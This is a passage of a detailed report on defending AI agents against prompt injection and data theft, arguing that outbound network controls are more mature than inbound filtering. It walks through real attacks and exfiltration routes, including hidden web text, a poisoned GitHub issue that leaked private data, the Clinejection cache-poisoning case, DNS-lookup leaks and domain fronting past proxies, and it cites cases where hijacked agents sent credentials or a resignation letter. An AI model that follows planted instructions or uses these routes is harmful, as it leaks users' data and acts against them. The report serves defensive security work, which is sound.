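# Controlling what AI agents send and what they read: why outbound filtering is ahead of inbound filtering

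## Why sending and reading are checked differently

An AI agent is a language model that does a task by calling tools and reading their results. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a web browser, a command line, an email client or a bank's payment system. The agent uses them to read text that strangers wrote (web pages, bug reports, shared documents, incoming email) and can also use them to send data out. An attacker who adds text to what the agent reads may be able to steer what it sends.

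Outbound controls are ahead of inbound controls because of the way agents work. An outbound control checks what leaves the agent's environment or where it goes. An inbound control checks what the agent reads or limits how far that text can influence it. Limits on where a program may send data are decades old and work on an agent much as they do on other software. Checks on whether incoming text will hijack a model are only a few years old, and attackers still get past them.

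### How an agent reads and acts

A language model cannot open a file or load a page by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request, known as a tool call. A program then carries out the request and adds the output to the conversation as a tool result.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, traces the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The program around the model builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model responds with a tool call, which is a request to run a command, in this case one that prints the README file. The program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats, possibly for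 hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces a message to the user.

The README file is now part of the same text as the instructions. Codex labels each message in the prompt with a role that indicates how much weight its content should have, ranked from system through developer and user down to assistant. But the model learned to apply this weighting in training, and no parser or permission system enforces it. Each new prompt in the cycle also begins with the entire previous prompt, so a sentence the agent read at its third step is still there at its thirtieth, unless the program has condensed the conversation to save space.

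A developer can place a check at two points in this cycle, before the program runs a tool call and before it appends the tool result. With tools that run on the vendor's own servers, such as Anthropic's web search, the vendor normally controls both points. Both checks are easy to install, but they differ in how much they can determine.

### From planted text to stolen data

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack called indirect prompt injection. Without talking to the model, the attacker plants instructions in untrusted content and waits for an agent to read and follow them. Untrusted content is anything the agent reads that someone other than its user or operator could have written. In one demonstration, text invisible to the human reader of a web page steered Microsoft's Bing Chat, which was reading the page from a browser sidebar.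 The paper compares processing untrusted text to running a stranger's code.

Exfiltration means moving private data to a place the attacker can read, and it can look harmless. For example, if an agent loads an image from the attacker's server and the image's address ends in the user's password, the server's log records the password.

The software developer Simon Willison wrote in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. A single connector to the code-hosting site GitHub once provided all three. It could read private repositories, read public issues, which anyone can file, and open pull requests, which are proposed code changes that others can see. To steal private material, an attacker only had to file an issue asking for it and wait for someone's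 agent to read the issue.

This theft fails if any one of the three conditions is missing. Willison lists seventeen reports of such attacks on real products between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the data's route out rather than by blocking the planted text that caused every attack.

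The trifecta describes data theft, but a hijacked agent can do other damage. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on the agent in the company's Atlas browser. OpenAI's automated attacker, a model trained to find injections, put a malicious email in a test user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions, and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. No secret left the company, and any sensible list of approved contacts would include the chief executive.

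### A closed question and an open one

An outbound destination check usually relies on a proxy, a program that all of the agent's traffic must pass through, and an allowlist of permitted destinations. The proxy compares the address of each request with the list and blocks the request if the address is not on it. The result does not depend on anything the model has read. An attacker who controls every word the model produces still cannot add an entry to the list, provided that the agent cannot alter the list or the proxy.

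An inbound check has to predict whether a piece of text will change what the model does, which depends on the text, the model, the task and everything else in the prompt. The user also normally wants the text to change what the model does. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a test task in which the user asks an agent to pay the bill in a text file. The file has to determine whom the agent pays and how much. An attacker who can edit the file may only need to change the account number, without writing anything that resembles an instruction. The check therefore has to distinguish wanted influence from unwanted influence, which requires knowing what the user meant.

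OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a real attack, an email that reads like an ordinary follow-up about a restructuring. Its action items include a note that the reader's "assistant tool" has authority to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time against ChatGPT when the user had asked for research on the day's emails. OpenAI reports that classifiers placed between an agent and the outside world do not usually catch attacks this well developed. In its view, detecting them amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

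*AI Injection Attacks*, by a Microsoft employee who works on browser security and blogs as ericlaw, finds that checking each site against a list fails to protect an agent from what it reads. Microsoft's reputation service, SmartScreen, blocks sites known for phishing or malware, but it would be unlikely to recognize a site that carries an injection. It also has no list of trustworthy sites; the closest it has is a list of high-traffic ones. Even a respectable site carries comments, advertisements and snippets from elsewhere, any of which can contain an attack, so approving a site's operator doesn't protect against attacks written by others whose text appears there.

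An address is much more informative when an agent sends data than when it reads, because it largely determines who receives the data, although an attacker may have an account at a permitted destination. OpenAI describes the same structure in terms from older security engineering. An attacker needs a source, a way to influence the system, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Developers can at least try to list the sinks, because they installed the tools. This takes care, since there are many ways a tool could leak data, which Willison calls "almost limitless".

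Outbound control is mature at checking where a message is going, but checking whether it contains something private is still an open problem. An agent under an attacker's influence can encode a password, split it across several requests, or paraphrase a confidential memo so that no phrase of the original survives. OpenAI's Safe Url mechanism for ChatGPT is meant to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. It then shows the user the data and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. Such checks are as new as the inbound ones. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, compared seven designs that police an agent from outside the model. They concluded that most restrict actions well but handle exfiltration poorly, along with side channels, which are leaks through some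 by-product of the agent's behavior.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection in 2022 after SQL injection, an attack on the language programs use to query databases. Developers have largely learned to prevent SQL injection, so it is natural to expect the same for prompt injection. Suppose a website looks up a record by pasting the name a visitor types into a SQL query. A visitor who types a quotation mark and then `OR 1=1` closes the name early and adds a condition that every record meets. With a little more punctuation to keep the query valid, the database returns the whole table.

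Parameterized queries solve this problem without anyone having to recognize a malicious name. The program first sends the query with a placeholder for the name. The database parses the query and fixes its structure before the program supplies the name. By then, it has already determined which parts are commands, so it treats a quotation mark in the name as just another character to compare.

A developer can also write a prompt with a gap for data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve them for interview. The gap exists only in the developer's code. The model receives everything as one run of tokens, the word fragments in which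 it processes text, and predicts the next token from all of them together. Narisetty and colleagues trace the problem to grammar. A parser can use SQL's grammar to separate code from data, but natural language has no grammar that makes this possible, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

Older flaws of the same family were addressed as SQL injection was, by separating code from data. Processors gained the ability to mark regions of memory as non-executable, which made attacks that smuggled in code as data less effective, and web developers began to encode user text so that browsers would not run it as script. Narisetty and colleagues summarize this history as "detection lost and structure won". They list no cure for prompt injection, but they infer that the separation has to happen outside the model.

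David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, takes much the same view. Training models to favor instructions over data, marking the data as data, and detecting attacks all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. A filter for known bad phrases fails because an attacker can keep rephrasing. Security engineers have long known about the "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. An ordinary confused deputy can be fixed, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises developers to focus on safeguards that limit what the system can do and do not rely on a model. He also recommends reducing the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor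 use for a language model.

OpenAI, which sells such agents, is nearly as blunt. In the Atlas post, it wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and likened it to scams and social engineering on the web. But the post focuses mainly on finding new attacks quickly and training the model against them, while the NCSC stresses fixed limits. By March 2026, OpenAI was also arguing for systems that contain the damage when manipulation succeeds, which is closer to the NCSC's advice.

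Neither statement is a proof, and training has made hijacking rarer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 99.79% rate of resistance to indirect injection in the company's own tests, though the security firm Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. But training does not give defenders an equivalent of the parameterized query, which blocks SQL injection however the attacker words the input.

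### Four tests of maturity

Calling one control mature and another immature needs a standard that applies to both. Four questions supply one:

1. Is the control on by default in shipped products?
2. Does it hold whatever an attacker gets the model to do?
3. Has it faced attackers who know how it works?
4. How much useful work does it cost?

Defaults matter because a known fix does not protect people who have not adopted it. David C recalls that researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s but that attacks peaked around 2010, when much of the web already relied on databases and few sites had dealt with the risk. Better defaults and methods came only after a decade of breaches, and the flaw is now rare.

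The criterion that a control should hold regardless of the model is an old one. Since the 1970s, security engineers have used the idea of a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access, that an attacker cannot tamper with, and that is small enough for someone to verify. A destination list behind a proxy can meet that description, but a classifier that reads the attacker's text cannot, because its verdict depends on what the attacker wrote. Willison is suspicious of products that advertise a 95% catch rate, which is a failing grade in web security. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker with fifty attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%.

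A static test uses attacks fixed in advance. In an adaptive test, attackers revise their attacks in response to the defense, so it shows how well the defense resists informed attackers. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, shows how much the results can differ. NIST staff tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic had released in October 2024 and that resisted known attacks well. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. A red team then developed new attacks on one set of tasks and tried them on tasks it had held back, and the success rate rose to 81%. Trying each attack 25 times instead of once also raised the average success rate across five attacker goals from 57% to 80%. The 11% result was accurate for the old attacks but nearly useless for predicting how well new ones would work. Outbound and action-limiting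 designs need adaptive tests too, but Narisetty and colleagues complain that the designers of these defenses have mostly reported static ones.

The loss of useful work has to be considered along with the other three, because an agent that can do nothing is perfectly secure. Ericlaw's example is a request to book a restaurant table, order flowers and email a calendar reminder to the user's wife. Attackers could not turn an agent against the user if it had no access to the user's accounts and data, but the agent could not do any of those errands either.

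### Three measures and one benchmark

Researchers use three measures to assess how secure an agent is and how useful it remains. Attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Clean utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, and utility under attack is the share it completes when there is one. Debenedetti and colleagues count a task as completed under attack only if the agent also causes none of the attacker's side effects. Other teams are less strict. In *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models against injection, the same case can count as a success for both the user and the attacker.

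Most of the published figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark built by Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank, and gives the agent 97 user tasks. Each attack case pairs a user task with an attacker's goal, such as emailing a security code to a stranger. Ordinary code then checks the state of the simulation to see whether the user's task was completed and whether the attacker's goal was met. The benchmark's designers avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection good enough to fool the agent might also fool the judge. The first version had 629 attack cases. *SecOPD* counts 949 in version 1.2.1, and all of the added cases are in the office workspace, which grew from 240 cases to 560. Part of that growth came from *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a US government version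 of the benchmark, which contributed attacker goals involving bulk data theft.

An attack success rate means little without a measure of how well the agent does its ordinary tasks. In 2024 Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, in part because weak models failed at the attacker's task just as they failed at the user's. A defense can also lower the attack rate by making the agent less capable. In *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, one guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but the agent also finished fewer clean tasks, down from 23 to 13 out of 32. The tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark are also short. Some need as many as 18 tool calls, but *AgentDyn* (2026), which introduces a harder benchmark, puts the average at three steps, far fewer than a working agent may take in an afternoon.

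## Listing what an agent reads and where it can send

Securing an agent starts with an inventory, because a developer cannot restrict a channel that nobody has written down. The inventory lists everything the agent reads and who can write to it, along with everything the agent can send and who can receive it.

A software team might run a coding agent on its public GitHub repository. When someone opens an issue (a bug report or request), the agent reads it, looks through the repository's documents and fetches web pages that seem relevant. To reproduce the bug, it installs packages, which are bundles of other people's code. It also holds an access token, a credential that lets it act on GitHub in the team's name, so it can comment on the issue and push code (upload changes) to the repository.

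Although the repository is public, the agent can still reach private data worth stealing, because the token is private data and so is every other credential on the machine where the agent runs.

### What the agent reads

| Inbound channel | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Issue titles, descriptions and comments | Anyone with a GitHub account |
| README and documentation files | The team and any outsider whose changes it accepts; in another project's repository, that project's contributors |
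| Fetched web pages | The site's operator, and anyone whose comments, listings or advertisements the site carries |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the tool |
| Package contents | The publisher, the publishers of any packages it depends on, and anyone who steals their credentials |
| Saved memory | The agent, and so anyone whose text it read in an earlier session |

Each entry in the second column has to name people. "GitHub" would be a poor entry because the same site hosts both a maintainer's README and a stranger's issue.

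Tool descriptions, which explain what each tool does and how to call it, are easy to overlook, but the model reads them before it sees any issue. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes local tools from remote ones. A developer can read a local tool's code and pin its version, but the operator of a remote tool can change its behavior at any time after the developer approves it. Some tools are hostile from the start. The security company ESET found thousands of malicious AI toolsets in public repositories, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* (2026).

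If an injection gets into an agent's saved notes, the agent reloads it every time it starts, so an injection from an issue the team closed in March could still steer the agent in June. Anthropic also warns that a main agent may trust a helper agent's summary more than a raw web page because the summary came from inside the system. The inventory should therefore list the summary under the people who wrote the page.

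The list should also include the project's settings, even though loading them doesn't look like reading. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code, its coding agent, that let a repository's contents take effect before the user had agreed to trust it. In the simplest case, which didn't require the model to read anything, the repository held a settings file with a startup command, and Claude Code ran the command before asking whether the user trusted the folder.

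The other is the user's own message. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee a ready-made prompt, and the employee pasted it into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Staff then shared the prompt on Slack to discuss it, until someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack.

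What a tool passes to the model also matters. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for injections and found about 70% of the injections in parts of a page that a browser does not display, such as comments in the page's code and the headers that a server sends ahead of the page. A developer who checks a page by looking at it in a browser would miss these, but the agent may still read them, depending on what its fetching tool strips out.

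### Where the agent can send

| Outbound channel | How data leaves | Does it also bring text in? |
|---|---|---|
| Web requests | The address or body of the request carries data to whoever runs the server | Yes, in the response |
| Name lookups | The name being looked up can contain data, which reaches whoever runs that domain's name server | Very little |
| Pushes | Files, branch names and commit messages become visible to anyone who can read the repository | Yes, when the agent next reads the repository |
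| Comments | Anyone can read them on a public issue | Yes, in the replies |
| Links or images that a viewer loads automatically | The viewer's software requests an address that the agent wrote | No |
| Package installs | A package's install script can send out whatever it can reach | Yes, in the package's files and output |
| Storage shared with other jobs | Another program reads what the agent left there | Yes, if other jobs write to it |

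Name lookups leak data because a computer has to turn a domain name into a numeric address before it can connect. If an agent looks up a name that begins with a password and ends in the attacker's domain, the query can reach the attacker's name server with the password in it. The password leaks even if a firewall then blocks the connection.

When an image loads automatically, the request comes from the computer displaying it, not from the agent's. The team might cut the agent off from the network entirely and still lose data when a maintainer's email program loads an image in the agent's daily summary. On a public issue, an attacker doesn't need an image, because they can read the agent's comment directly.

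Most of these channels, including GitHub's, carry data both ways. The credential scan that GitHub added to its own agent connector accounts for this by checking data going both to and from public repositories (GitHub, 2025). Installing a package is more dangerous than the read operation it resembles on a list of permissions, because the package's scripts may run immediately, with the agent's access to files and the network.

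Each outbound row should also list what its credential allows. A hijacked agent can only post comments if its token is limited to commenting on issues, but a token that can push to every repository the team owns puts all of that code at risk, even code the agent never normally touches.

### Why approval of a connector does not cover its data

An agent usually reaches a service such as GitHub through a connector, a program that offers the service's functions as tools. Many connectors follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A security team can review a connector's source code, check its signature and pin it to one version. These checks can show that the program is sound, but they don't cover the text that passes through it. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes its malware checks and then loads a poisoned README into the model's prompt. The logs may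 not help afterwards, because they show only a successful, authorized call.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates the GitHub attack that Willison described. The company's researchers filed a malicious issue on a test account's public repository and asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent then published details from the account's private repositories, including the user's salary and plans to move to South America.

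Every tool worked as designed, so Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the connector. Claude's desktop app asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but many users choose to always allow them. Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, proposed a rule that an agent may access only one repository per session. This would protect the team's other code, but the triage agent could not do any task that involves two repositories.

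A list of approved sites has the same weakness. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 285 sites in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The site's operator had written them on 179 of these sites. On 25 they were in material the site hosted for others, such as job postings, and on 81 they were in comments and other user posts. So on 106 of the 285 sites, or 37%, vetting the operator would not have covered the person who wrote the injection.

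Operators wrote about 81% of the individual injections, so a list of trustworthy operators would still keep out many of them. It would help the triage agent much less, because that agent's list has to include GitHub.

A legitimate website can also direct an agent to content that an attacker controls. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* (2026) covers a study of llms.txt files, which websites publish to guide AI agents through their documentation. Researchers found 120 domains whose files contained references that nobody had claimed. A criminal could claim one of these references and decide what an agent finds there, even though the site's operator wrote the file.

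### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose makers have reported five million installs. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers set up an issue-triage agent, much like the one in the example, on their GitHub repository. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, and anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue. The agent could run commands, edit files and fetch web pages, and each issue's title went directly into its prompt.

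*Clinejection* (Adnan Khan, 2026) describes the flaw. In every test on a copy of the repository, Claude followed instructions in an issue title and installed a package Khan had chosen. The package's script ran during installation, before the model could inspect it.

Cline had restricted the agent's GitHub token, and the only secret the agent could reach directly was its Claude API key. But the agent shared a cache with Cline's other automated jobs, which stored downloaded packages there. An attacker in control of the triage job could replace those packages with altered ones. The job that published Cline's nightly test version would then load the altered packages and run the attacker's code, giving it access to credentials that could also publish the production version.

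Khan reported all this privately on January 1, 2026, followed up three times without a substantive reply, and went public on February 9. Cline removed the triage agent that day, stopped its release jobs from using the cache, and began replacing its credentials. However, it deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active.

On February 17, someone used that token to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool. According to OSV's advisory, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the release stayed up for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw, an unrelated and non-malicious open-source package, alongside the tool. The rest of the tool was unchanged, and Cline's editor extensions were unaffected. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of about 4,000 downloads.

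The thief certainly misused the token, but how they obtained it is uncertain. Khan noticed failures in Cline's nightly release job between January 31 and February 3 that looked like cache poisoning, possibly with a tool Khan had published. Khan considers the triage agent the most obvious way in but has not confirmed it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* qualifies the same link with "reportedly", and the OSV advisory does not mention prompt injection. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) is more definite and blames a bug hunter who found Khan's test before Khan published it.

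A reviewer who looked only at the token's permissions would probably have approved this agent. The danger came from the storage it shared with other jobs, listed in the last row of the outbound table. The inventory therefore needs to record, for every place an agent can write, which program reads the data next and what credentials that program holds.

Khan recommended keeping the agent but taking away its ability to run commands or edit files, so that it could only read files and make the few GitHub calls that triage requires. It could still sort and answer issues, but it could not install packages to reproduce a bug. The team in the example would have to decide whether that work is worth the exposure.

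### Attacks found in the wild

Most of what is publicly known about hijacked agents comes from researchers attacking systems to show that it can be done. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four such demonstrations in about ten days in July. These demonstrations can't show how often anyone tries such attacks on real targets.

Khodayari and colleagues scanned the public web and confirmed 15,387 prompt injections, most of them from October 2025 pages in Common Crawl. More than half, 8,469, were attempts to spoil a model's output, for example by demanding random numbers. There were also 4,093 instructions to AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, 3,096 traps to expose bots, and 1,521 attempts to promote a product, a website or a job candidate. Only 13 were attempts to extract secrets or a system's hidden instructions. Commands appeared in 157, some of them destructive,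 which would matter more for an agent that can run them than for a search engine.

They also tested how well such text works in 5,200 trials, in which 13 models had to summarize a page. Smaller models followed it up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, but only 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when the page kept its structure.

Google's scan of Common Crawl also found mainly pranks, search-engine manipulation and attempts to deter AI agents. The few attempts at data theft were crude, and some looked like website owners experimenting. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the starting number.

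Both scans probably miss the most capable attackers, because they began by searching for known phrases (3,963 in Khodayari and colleagues' scan). An injection written as ordinary business prose would contain none of them. Common Crawl also leaves out private email, private documents and most social media. The results are therefore good evidence that crude injections are common, but only weak evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

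Criminals have started to use the technique, mostly by adding it to existing kinds of fraud. In December 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that a scam page selling "military glasses" contained 24 hidden injection attempts meant to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve it. The team knew of no confirmed case of this working on a deployed reviewer.

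*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign, found by the security company Zscaler, that is closer to the triage agent's work. Criminals built a fake documentation page for a Python library and pushed it up the search rankings. In hidden text, they told coding agents that fixing an error required a $3 license key, payable in cryptocurrency. Zscaler tested its own agent on the page with 26 models, and four of them made the payment. In a second campaign, a fake site posed as the cryptocurrency service DeBank. Two models rated it legitimate, but neither did when given the real site for comparison.

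Email is another way for hidden instructions to reach an agent. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes messages, analyzed by the security company Barracuda, that each carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions for an AI assistant. If the reader overlooked the message, the assistant's summary might present it as urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

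Criminals without the skill to write injections may soon be able to buy them. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reports that the security company Proofpoint has seen sellers on closed criminal forums advertise subscriptions to injection tools. All four companies sell protection against such attacks, which gives them a reason to publicize the threat, though Unit 42 and Zscaler each described actual pages. The Cline incident is harder to classify because someone used a stolen credential against real users, which no research demonstration requires, but then installed a harmless program.

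## Restricting where an agent can send data

With the inventory complete, a developer can start on the outbound channels. There are five steps, and the order matters because the later ones rely on the earlier ones:

1. Block all network access by default.
2. Route permitted traffic through a proxy that the agent cannot avoid.
3. Give the proxy a short allowlist for each task.
4. Keep credentials outside the sandbox.
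5. Log every refusal.

A sandbox, enforced by an operating system or virtual machine, limits which files a program can read or change and which computers it can contact. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from its AI red team, lists network restrictions as one of three mandatory controls for coding agents. The other two stop an agent from writing outside its working folder and from changing configuration files. They also protect the network restrictions, because an agent that can rewrite its own settings may be able to remove them.

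### Blocking the network by default

A network restriction enforced by the operating system applies to a command and every process it starts. The program around a model could instead inspect each command and refuse any that appears to use the network, but NVIDIA's red team considers this insufficient because the inspection ends when the command starts. For example, a command that runs a project's tests may look harmless but start a script that opens its own connection.

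On Linux, Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code runs commands in a separate network namespace, a private copy of the system's networking with no link to the real network. On macOS, it uses Apple's Seatbelt framework to block every connection except the one to the sandbox's proxy. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox software for agents, disables networking in its Docker containers and gives its virtual machines no network device. An injection may still get the model to run any command, but the command can't connect directly to the outside network.

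That guarantee covers only what runs inside the boundary. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but Claude Code's web-fetching tool, local connectors and hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) run outside it, so a rule that stops a shell command from contacting a site does not stop the web-fetching tool. Similarly, the firewall around GitHub's coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, covers processes that the agent starts from its command line, but not connectors or the setup steps that run beforehand. To cover everything, Anthropic recommends putting the whole Claude Code process inside a container or virtual machine. Each row of the outbound table in the inventory needs a boundary that covers it.

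A flaw in the operating system's kernel, its innermost layer, could also let code escape. Seatbelt and most containers share the host's kernel, so NVIDIA's red team recommends a full virtual machine, which has its own kernel.

### A proxy with no way around it

Most agents need some network access, so the sandbox has a single exit, through a proxy running outside it. Claude Code uses environment variables to direct commands to the proxy. A hostile program can ignore these settings, but it still can't get around the proxy because the sandbox has no other route out. Many legitimate programs, including most database drivers, also ignore the settings, so they can't connect even when their destination is on the allowlist.

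The proxy also prevents most leaks through name lookups. Claude Code's proxy and OpenShell's both check a domain name against the allowlist before looking it up, so a query containing a stolen password never reaches the attacker's name server. Both then refuse to connect if the name resolves to certain local addresses, including the one where a program on a cloud server can request that server's credentials.

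A proxy can enforce rules only on the traffic it can read. By default, Claude Code's proxy reads the name of the requested site but doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox could exploit this through domain fronting, in which a request names a permitted site outside the encryption and a different site inside it. A hosting network that serves both sites then delivers the request to the one named inside. A proxy can prevent this by decrypting the traffic and comparing the two names.

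OpenShell decrypts web traffic by default and makes that comparison, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*. Decryption also lets the proxy distinguish reading a page from uploading a file. But every program in the sandbox then has to trust the proxy's certificate, and some will not.

### A short allowlist for each task

An allowlist guarantees that an agent can send data only to the destinations on it. How much protection this gives depends on who can receive data at those destinations, so a list of five destinations for one task is much easier to judge than a general list for every task the agent might do.

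The issue-triage agent from the inventory might need GitHub's API (the interface through which programs use the site) and one package registry. OpenShell ties each allowed destination to particular programs and can restrict it to read-only requests, which would let the agent download packages but not publish them. A read-only request can still carry data in its address, but the data reaches only the site's operator and whoever can read the site's logs. Copilot's firewall accepts rules for part of a site, so an organization can allow only one project's folder on a package server.

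A short list also rules out open-ended web research, since nobody can predict which sites the agent will need. OpenAI's Codex works around this with a search cache, an index of pages OpenAI has already collected. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* presents the cache as a way to reduce exposure to injections on live pages. The cache also helps prevent data leaks, because the attacker's server never receives a request. When OpenAI runs Codex internally, it restricts web fetching to the cache, allows expected destinations, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

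Vendors' default lists tend to be long. The one for cloud sessions of Claude Code, which run on Anthropic's servers, has more than 100 entries and includes every address under `amazonaws.com` and under Cloudflare's storage domain. Many developers need these addresses, but an attacker can also rent storage from Amazon or Cloudflare. A developer who does not need the default list can switch it off and write a shorter one.

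Claude Code also has an automatic mode that keeps the allowlist as short as possible. Claude names the sites each command needs, a second model reviews them, and access ends when the command does. But an allowlist is strong partly because it is independent of the agent, and this mode gives up some of that independence. An injection that has misled Claude can influence which sites it requests, and the reviewing model must then judge whether to allow them. Administrators can lock the list to prevent such additions.

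### Credentials outside the sandbox

An agent cannot leak credentials it cannot read, and GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains how the company applied this principle to Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents as automated jobs. Automated jobs normally keep credentials in settings and files that every process on the machine can read. A hijacked agent with command-line access could search those files, along with logs and system records, and upload what it found or hide it in a public comment.

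GitHub therefore runs the agent in its own container and keeps the credentials in others. The agent's requests to its language model go through a proxy that adds the key, and a separate gateway holds the credentials for connectors. The agent still needs compilers and other tools from the host machine, so GitHub gives it read-only access to the host's files and covers selected paths with empty folders.

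Claude Code can do something similar on a developer's own computer by masking a credential. A command that reads the credential gets a placeholder that would be useless to an attacker, and the proxy substitutes the real value in requests to approved sites. The developer has to set this up. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read most of the computer, including files that hold credentials, and Anthropic supplies no built-in list of files to hide. Codex's cloud version takes a simpler approach and deletes the secrets used during setup before the agent starts work.

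A hijacked agent can still use a credential that it cannot read. The proxy adds the credential to any request whose destination is on the list, including a malicious one. In cloud sessions of Claude Code, a proxy keeps the user's GitHub token out of the agent's virtual machine and rejects attempts to delete branches, but it does not limit which branches the agent can change. A team has to set that limit with GitHub's branch rules or by giving the agent a token with fewer permissions.

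### A record of refusals

A log of refused requests can contain the first visible sign that an agent has been hijacked, although logging itself blocks nothing. The log also shows which legitimate destinations are missing from the allowlist, so a team can start with a short list and add to it. OpenShell records the destination, the program that tried to reach it and the reason for the refusal. Copilot's firewall puts a warning in the pull request, where a reviewer is likely to see it, with the blocked address and the command responsible.

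The record should be stored outside the sandbox so that the agent cannot edit it. Isolation can also hide activity from a company's existing security software. This happened with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, which runs code in a virtual machine. Customers' security tools could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, though it acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

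### What is on by default

All four vendors offer these controls, but their defaults differ considerably.

| Product | Network access by default | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's computer | Off for commands; Codex asks before running one that needs it | The domain proxy is also off, so turning on network access alone permits every destination |
| Codex in the cloud | On during setup, off while the agent works | Whether someone has turned it on for the environment |
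| Claude Code on the user's computer | The sandbox is off; after the user turns it on, its allowlist starts empty | Web-fetching tools, connectors and hooks run outside the sandbox |
| Claude Code in the cloud | Limited to the default allowlist | The list includes storage that anyone can rent |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | Limited to GitHub's own hosts and a recommended list of package sources | The firewall does not cover connectors or setup steps |
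| NVIDIA OpenShell | All destinations blocked | Rules about types of request log violations but do not block them |

When its sandbox is off, Claude Code relies on permission rules and requests for approval. If a user turns the sandbox on but a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands outside the sandbox unless an administrator has changed a setting. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside Microsoft's Linux environment.

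NVIDIA recommends starting OpenShell (last row) in audit mode, in which the proxy records forbidden requests but still forwards them, and switching to enforcement after checking the rules. Until a team switches, a read-only rule still lets writes through.

GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) introduced controls that let organization administrators turn the firewall on for every repository and prevent developers from adding destinations for individual repositories. By default, these settings are controlled separately for each repository.

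Outbound control is therefore a mature technology that a developer cannot assume is switched on.

### Why approval prompts are a weak substitute

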